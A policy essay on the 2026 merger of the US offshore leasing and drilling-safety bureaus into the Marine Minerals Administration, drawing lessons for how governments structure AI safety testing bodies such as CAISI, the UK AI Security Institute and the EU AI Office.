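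Only some permit delays protect people. A permit may be late because an engineer is questioning the well design, or because two bureaus keep their records in different systems. Interior can remove the second kind of delay without making drilling less safe. But a director under pressure to shorten permit times may find it easier to push the engineer to approve the design than to fix the record systems.

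On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, Senators Martin Heinrich and Alex Padilla and Representatives Jared Huffman and Luz Rivas, all Democrats, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate the plan. They asked whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). "Firewall" overstates the separation, since the two bureaus shared a supervisor. Walter Cruickshank credited the division with bringing a safety official into senior meetings, but he thinks a merged bureau can still give safety the same prominence if its managers want to.

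### Who wanted the merger

Many critics called the merger a gift to the oil industry. James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for energy companies, denied that the industry had pushed for it. He told Northey and Stevenson that the industry had considered the 2010 breakup unnecessary but not "inherently objectionable". He said people had discussed reunification ever since, and that Interior was acting now because it wanted to be more efficient as it took on seabed mining.

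Noe is not a neutral source, since his clients include the National Ocean Industries Association, which endorsed the merger the day it was announced. But his account fits other evidence about who supported the merger. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that many veterans of the offshore programme had advocated it. A lobbyist for a seabed mining company said that the mining industry had pressed for faster permits and "clearer lines of authority", which is close to what Burgum delivered.

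It may not matter much whether oil companies asked for the merger. The administration had already made "energy dominance" its policy, and Interior gave that policy as a reason for the merger. If elected politicians push the MMA towards production, as Carrigan argues they pushed the MMS, the agency will face that pressure whether or not companies lobbied over its structure.

### Fewer staff and more to oversee

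The merger coincided with deep staff cuts. BOEM and BSEE together employed about 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to Northey and Stevenson. But hundreds had already left through buyouts and early retirement before the MMA existed. The table shows the Interior Department's 2027 request, with the two bureaus' earlier figures combined for comparison.

| Millions of dollars, except staff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
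|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 431.6 | 403.0 | 296.2 |
| Total budget minus rents and fees from industry | 328.7 | 280.0 | 160.9 |
| Oil and gas leasing, permits and inspections | 239.3 | 234.9 | 186.2 |
| Environmental programmes and enforcement | 80.0 | 78.7 | 52.5 |
| Seabed minerals | 13.8 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| Leadership and management | 47.3 | 37.5 | 30.2 |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 1,304 | 1,096 | 874 |

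Press reports of a 42 percent budget cut refer to the second row, the money from taxpayers. The bureau's total budget would fall less, by about 27 percent, because the rents and fees that industry pays would rise.

Little of this cut comes from removing duplicate managers. Leadership and management would lose $7.3 million, about 7 percent of the total reduction, though some savings on support staff may be counted under other headings. Ending the offshore wind programmes would save about $30 million and account for roughly half of the lost positions. Most of the rest would come from oil and gas work, which would lose $43 million and 109 positions. Interior describes the oil and gas reduction only as streamlining and does not divide it between leasing staff and rig inspectors.

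In 2026 BSEE had its own budget line of $157 million for operations, safety and regulation. As part of the merger, Interior put that work under the same heading as lease sales, so Congress can no longer tell from the main budget lines whether a cut falls on safety.

Congress may not agree to the request. For 2026, the administration asked it to cut BOEM's budget by 30 percent, from $211.2 million to $148.2 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but Interior's tables show that Congress gave BOEM about $191 million. In August, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee had approved $42.7 billion for 2027 for the whole bill that funds Interior and related agencies, compared with a request of $34.8 billion.

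A separate safety bureau would have faced the same shortages. In autumn 2025, while BSEE was still independent of BOEM, its top safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels" for the leasing it already had to handle. After the press reported the comment, the administration put the official on leave. As PEER had warned in 2010, working for a separate safety bureau did not protect the official.

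Meanwhile, the work is growing. A 2025 budget law requires at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf by 2040 and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet by 2032. The Gulf had one sale a year from 2021 to 2024, and Interior scheduled three for 2026 alone, according to the Interior Department's *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). Cruickshank pointed out that more sales need not overwhelm the staff until companies buy the leases and decide to drill, and that managers could move wind specialists to oil and gas. The delay between sales and drilling gives the MMA some time, but many of the wind specialists have taken buyouts or hold positions that Interior wants to cut.

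### The first months

The MMA is also creating an industry that it will have to police. Six days after the merger, it proposed leasing more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa for mining, over the opposition of the territory's governor. Matt Giacona, its acting director, called the proposal "an important step" towards a domestic supply of critical minerals, according to MarineLink's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa* (2026). Giacona had previously run BOEM, where his job included promoting lease sales, and by July he was also responsible for the safety of leaseholders' operations.

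*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a single company bid $6 million for the whole area at the auction in November. That is about 20 cents an acre. The MMA is considering another sale off the Northern Mariana Islands.

By then Giacona had left for Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the Macondo well. His last day was 4 September, less than two months after the merger, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton*. Officials moved to industry under every earlier arrangement too, so this does not count against the merger. But the merger makes such moves matter more, because an official considering a job with a drilling contractor may now oversee both leases and well safety. Limits on taking such jobs would address this more directly than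 another reorganisation.

Mike Olsen replaced Giacona. In late November the Marine Minerals Administration listed Olsen as acting director, with one acting deputy for policy and leasing and another for safety and operations. The two deputy posts preserve some of the old separation of leasing and safety inside the new bureau. But the leasing deputy is also the chief financial officer, which could give the leasing side more say over the safety side's budget. Each region has a single director, and the structure due by April 2027 should show whether inspectors report to those regional directors or to the safety deputy.

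Interior has also proposed revising its Arctic drilling regulations, which require companies to be able to drill a relief well in the same season if they lose control of a well. Bud's Offshore Energy calls that requirement one of the worst in the programme's history and says it makes Arctic drilling unfeasible. Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks", but that promise applied only to the transition. If the final rules are weaker, the merger may not be the reason, because BSEE also loosened rules under the same president when it was a separate bureau.

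It is too early to say whether the merger has made drilling more or less safe. Serious blowouts are too rare for a few quiet years to prove much, and leases sold in 2026 may not lead to drilling for some time. The number of inspections will give an earlier signal if Interior counts them consistently. It reported more than 10,500 for the 2025 fiscal year in its budget and about 12,000 for 2025 in the order. If the number falls, the staff cuts will be an obvious explanation, and it will be hard to tell how much the merger contributed. Disputes in which safety staff wanted to delay a project and the director had to decide would provide better evidence, but the MMA has no duty to publish them.

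## Applying the case to AI safety oversight

The Minerals Management Service rarely comes up in debates about AI oversight, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for an AI regulator modelled on its breakup. One blog post that does discuss the agency, *Regulatory Capture* (2026), presents it as a textbook case of a regulator serving its industry. The post warns that the companies best able to advise governments on AI's risks also have the clearest interest in weak rules. It credits public attention, careers outside the industry and well-funded technical staff with keeping food safety regulators in Sweden, South Korea and Singapore fairly independent, but does not mention separating industry promotion from safety regulation.

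Companies may also capture AI policy before there is an agency to split up. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), 15 pointed to companies' influence over which questions policymakers take up. Reorganising an agency would do little to reduce that influence.

### Nuclear precedents

Nuclear power offers closer precedents. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who answered to the same commissioners as the promotional side, much as the leasing and safety bureaus later shared a supervisor at Interior. Critics were not satisfied, and at hearings in 1972 on emergency cooling, which keeps a reactor core from melting if it loses its water, some of the government's own experts doubted that the commission's rules were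 adequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress wrote this division into law, and it has lasted more than fifty years, while the separation of offshore leasing and safety lasted less than fifteen. The law is probably only part of the reason. After the 1973 oil embargo, many politicians wanted an agency that could concentrate on energy research, so the split also had supporters on the promotional side.

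The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined promotion and oversight since 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) discuss what this could teach those designing global AI governance. One argument for the dual mandate is that countries accept inspectors partly because they get technical help in return. But a 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which Law and Ho cite, found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes.

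The MMS did not need such a bargain. Companies could not drill without its permission, so it could insist on inspections. American and British AI testers are closer to the IAEA's position, because they see unreleased models only if the companies agree. Offering the companies help may persuade them to grant access.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), work on domestic safety often concentrates on managing risk. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, much like the safety case Britain adopted for oil platforms after Piper Alpha. Most AI researchers who borrow from nuclear regulation do not focus on who reports to whom.

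The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has proposed a fuller institutional design. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommended taking the US AI Safety Institute out of the Commerce Department and giving it a statute and the power to license AI developers. The president would nominate a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, and the Senate would confirm them. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority, and industry fees could fund the panel's work. The National Commission's plan for offshore drilling provided less separation, since it kept the agency inside Interior under a single director.

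ControlAI conceded in a footnote that the move would have drawbacks, and that lawmakers might leave the institute where it was or put it in another department. It advised only against putting the institute in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, where legal restrictions on dealing with Americans would make it hard to work with US companies.

### Where testing and promotion sit now

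Three months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute in his department, within the measurement laboratory the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it conflicting mandates. CAISI tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It must also serve as the industry's main contact in government, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and work towards US dominance of international AI standards.

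*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director in April 2026, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Fall resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director became acting director.

CAISI also stopped publishing its model reviews. The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had ordered a pause while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, announced a letter to the White House in June (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Commerce in August.

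By autumn the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two White House officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

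The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also seeks AI investment and encourages public services to use AI. The institute tests models and does research but can't stop a release. In February 2025 the department announced the institute's current name together with an agreement to explore how public services could use AI from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

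The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy directorate, which also supports AI research and computing centres. But the Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

### Control without a statute

The United States has no comparable law, but its government took two leading models off the market in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, had suggested a lighter approach. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of designing a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Companies could give the government access for up to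 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, and Commerce, through NIST, would only be consulted. The order expressly authorised no licensing requirement.

Ten days later, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July.

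*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides in practice when companies may release their best models, without authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found export law a strained basis for the action, because Commerce had itself rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government has not published its review framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, notes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the participating companies know the details.

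This case differs from the usual story about the MMS because a department that promotes American AI restricted two American products, at considerable cost to their maker. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries more about favouritism than leniency, because officials could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. Moving safety staff elsewhere would not prevent that. Conner wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict models, require officials to disclose its use, and let courts review it.

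### How close is the likeness?

| | MMS before 2010 | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income collected from industry | Billions of dollars a year | No royalties | No royalties | No royalties, but possible fines |
| Duty to promote the industry | In law | In the secretary's instructions | Held by its ministry | Law aims at both innovation and safety |
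| Dependence on companies | Borrowed technical standards | Needs consent to test unreleased models | Needs consent to test unreleased models | Can demand information and access |
| Safety head reports to | MMS director, also in charge of leasing | NIST and, informally, the White House | Technology ministry | Digital policy directorate |

The MMS raised more for the Treasury than any agency except the tax service, according to *US Agency Lets Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules* (Blumenthal and Bolstad, 2010). AI companies pay ordinary taxes, but they hold no federal leases and owe no royalties. Elsewhere in the industry, however, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences, which the Commerce Department issues. The difference in income matters less than it appears to,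 because revenue collection had little to do with the blowout.

The duty to promote the industry is a better match, although CAISI's should be easier to remove. Congress gave the MMS its duty to develop offshore oil. CAISI's role as the AI industry's advocate abroad came from a commerce secretary, so a secretary could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

The clearest warning from the MMS is about depending on companies for expertise. Two weeks after the Macondo blowout, the agency finalised a regulation on controlling undersea pressures, using language from the American Petroleum Institute. The two favourable public comments came from an industry group and from BP, according to a press account excerpted in SEJ's *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*. AI testers rely on companies even more heavily, for access to the models as well as for knowledge of how they work.

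Many people with that knowledge have also worked for the companies. The White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Commerce said only that it had decided on a different direction. Barring everyone from the leading laboratories would reduce conflicts of interest but leave the centre with few candidates who have built such models. Limits on shareholdings and on later jobs in the industry would exclude fewer of those candidates.

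The government owns the seabed, so it can attach conditions to a drilling lease, and a rig stays where inspectors can find it. But an AI company owns its model, and once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. An AI safety office therefore needs authority before release, which CAISI lacks. Making CAISI independent without giving it that authority would only make its advice more independent.

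The government is also a military customer for AI. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such systems. Officials who want a model for military use may press for its early release, or punish a developer that restricts how they use it. Interior faced political pressure for more oil, but it did not need a particular company's well for its own use.

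### A disputed release

Suppose Congress had given the government power to delay the release of a dangerous model. Testers find that a new model can break into well-defended company networks, and they want to hold it back for 60 days. The department responsible for AI wants it released now, because a foreign rival has just launched something similar and the Pentagon is waiting for the model.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who sets the budget | Who can abolish the office |
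|---|---|---|---|
| Sister bureau, like BSEE | The official above both bureaus | Congress, after a request from the department | The secretary, by internal order |
| Protected agency inside a department | The agency's director | Congress, with fees covering some costs | Congress |
| Independent commission | A majority of commissioners | Congress, with fees covering most costs | Congress |

If the safety office is a sister bureau of the one that promotes AI, the head of safety takes the objection to an official who supervises both. That official approves the release. The head of safety can put the objection in writing, but the public may never learn of it. If such disputes become troublesome, the secretary can merge the two bureaus, as Burgum did with the offshore bureaus.

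In a protected agency, the director orders the delay and the secretary can't overrule it. The department can still ask Congress for a smaller budget the following year, and the president may be able to replace the director at once. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the president from dismissing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director without cause. So the fixed term that the National Commission recommended in 2011 would give a director much less security today than it appeared to then.

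An independent commission would have to vote, so a president who wanted the model released would need to persuade a majority or change who sat on the commission. Staggered terms would make changing the members slower. Commissioners could publish their reasons and their dissents. But they might need weeks to hear from the company and study the tests, so the law would have to let staff impose a short delay before the vote.

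### What happened to the nuclear regulator

The NRC has most of the protections that ControlAI proposed. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and industry fees cover most of its budget. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send significant rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. In May, he told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its safety rules and cut staff as it reorganised to speed up licensing. Other orders that day directed the Energy and Defense departments to advance certain reactors under their own authority, without NRC licences. In June, Trump dismissed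 Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause.

A president can put heavy pressure on a commission without changing its statute, and can move some of its work to departments that favour the industry. An AI commission would be open to the same tactic if the Pentagon or the Commerce Department kept separate powers to approve models.

The statute still limited what Trump could do to the NRC. He could not merge it into the Energy Department with an internal order, and the changes he made required public orders and an open dismissal. Congress would not have to create the agency again to restore its independence. For those who want AI safety kept apart from promotion, this statutory protection is an advantage over the offshore arrangement, though it would not have helped with the decisions made before independence was restored.

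### The case for keeping the jobs together

Separation has drawbacks even when politicians respect it. An independent body would compete with NIST, the NSA and AI companies for the few people who can test the most advanced models. It might also lack access to classified test results. Keeping the testers near the officials who write technical standards lets both groups use the same expertise.

Coordination between agencies is already difficult. The June order divided the work among several agencies and gave a leading role to the Treasury, which is relatively new to AI, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Reuters reported that a White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce as a reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the president's staff. A separate commission would add another organisation to consult, possibly when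 a dangerous model was about to be released.

An independent safety body may also have no influence. Some people told ABC News that reporting to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. There is some evidence for this fear, because the centre stopped publishing its reviews after the White House became involved in managing it. But a temporary pause during a reorganisation could be innocent.

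A body responsible only for safety may also block too much. Trump complained in a May 2025 order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also deterred builders, so the regulator was not solely responsible. But the concern applies to AI. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers, but delaying its release can also keep hospitals and banks from finding and fixing those weaknesses first. A safety office needs a legal duty to weigh the harm from such delays, or another official will insist on doing so instead.

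Congress could protect some of the testers' independence without moving them out of the department. It could require the centre to publish its evaluations on a fixed schedule, with secret details removed, and to record when a superior overruled its advice. The testers would keep their colleagues and their access to the department. Officials who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.
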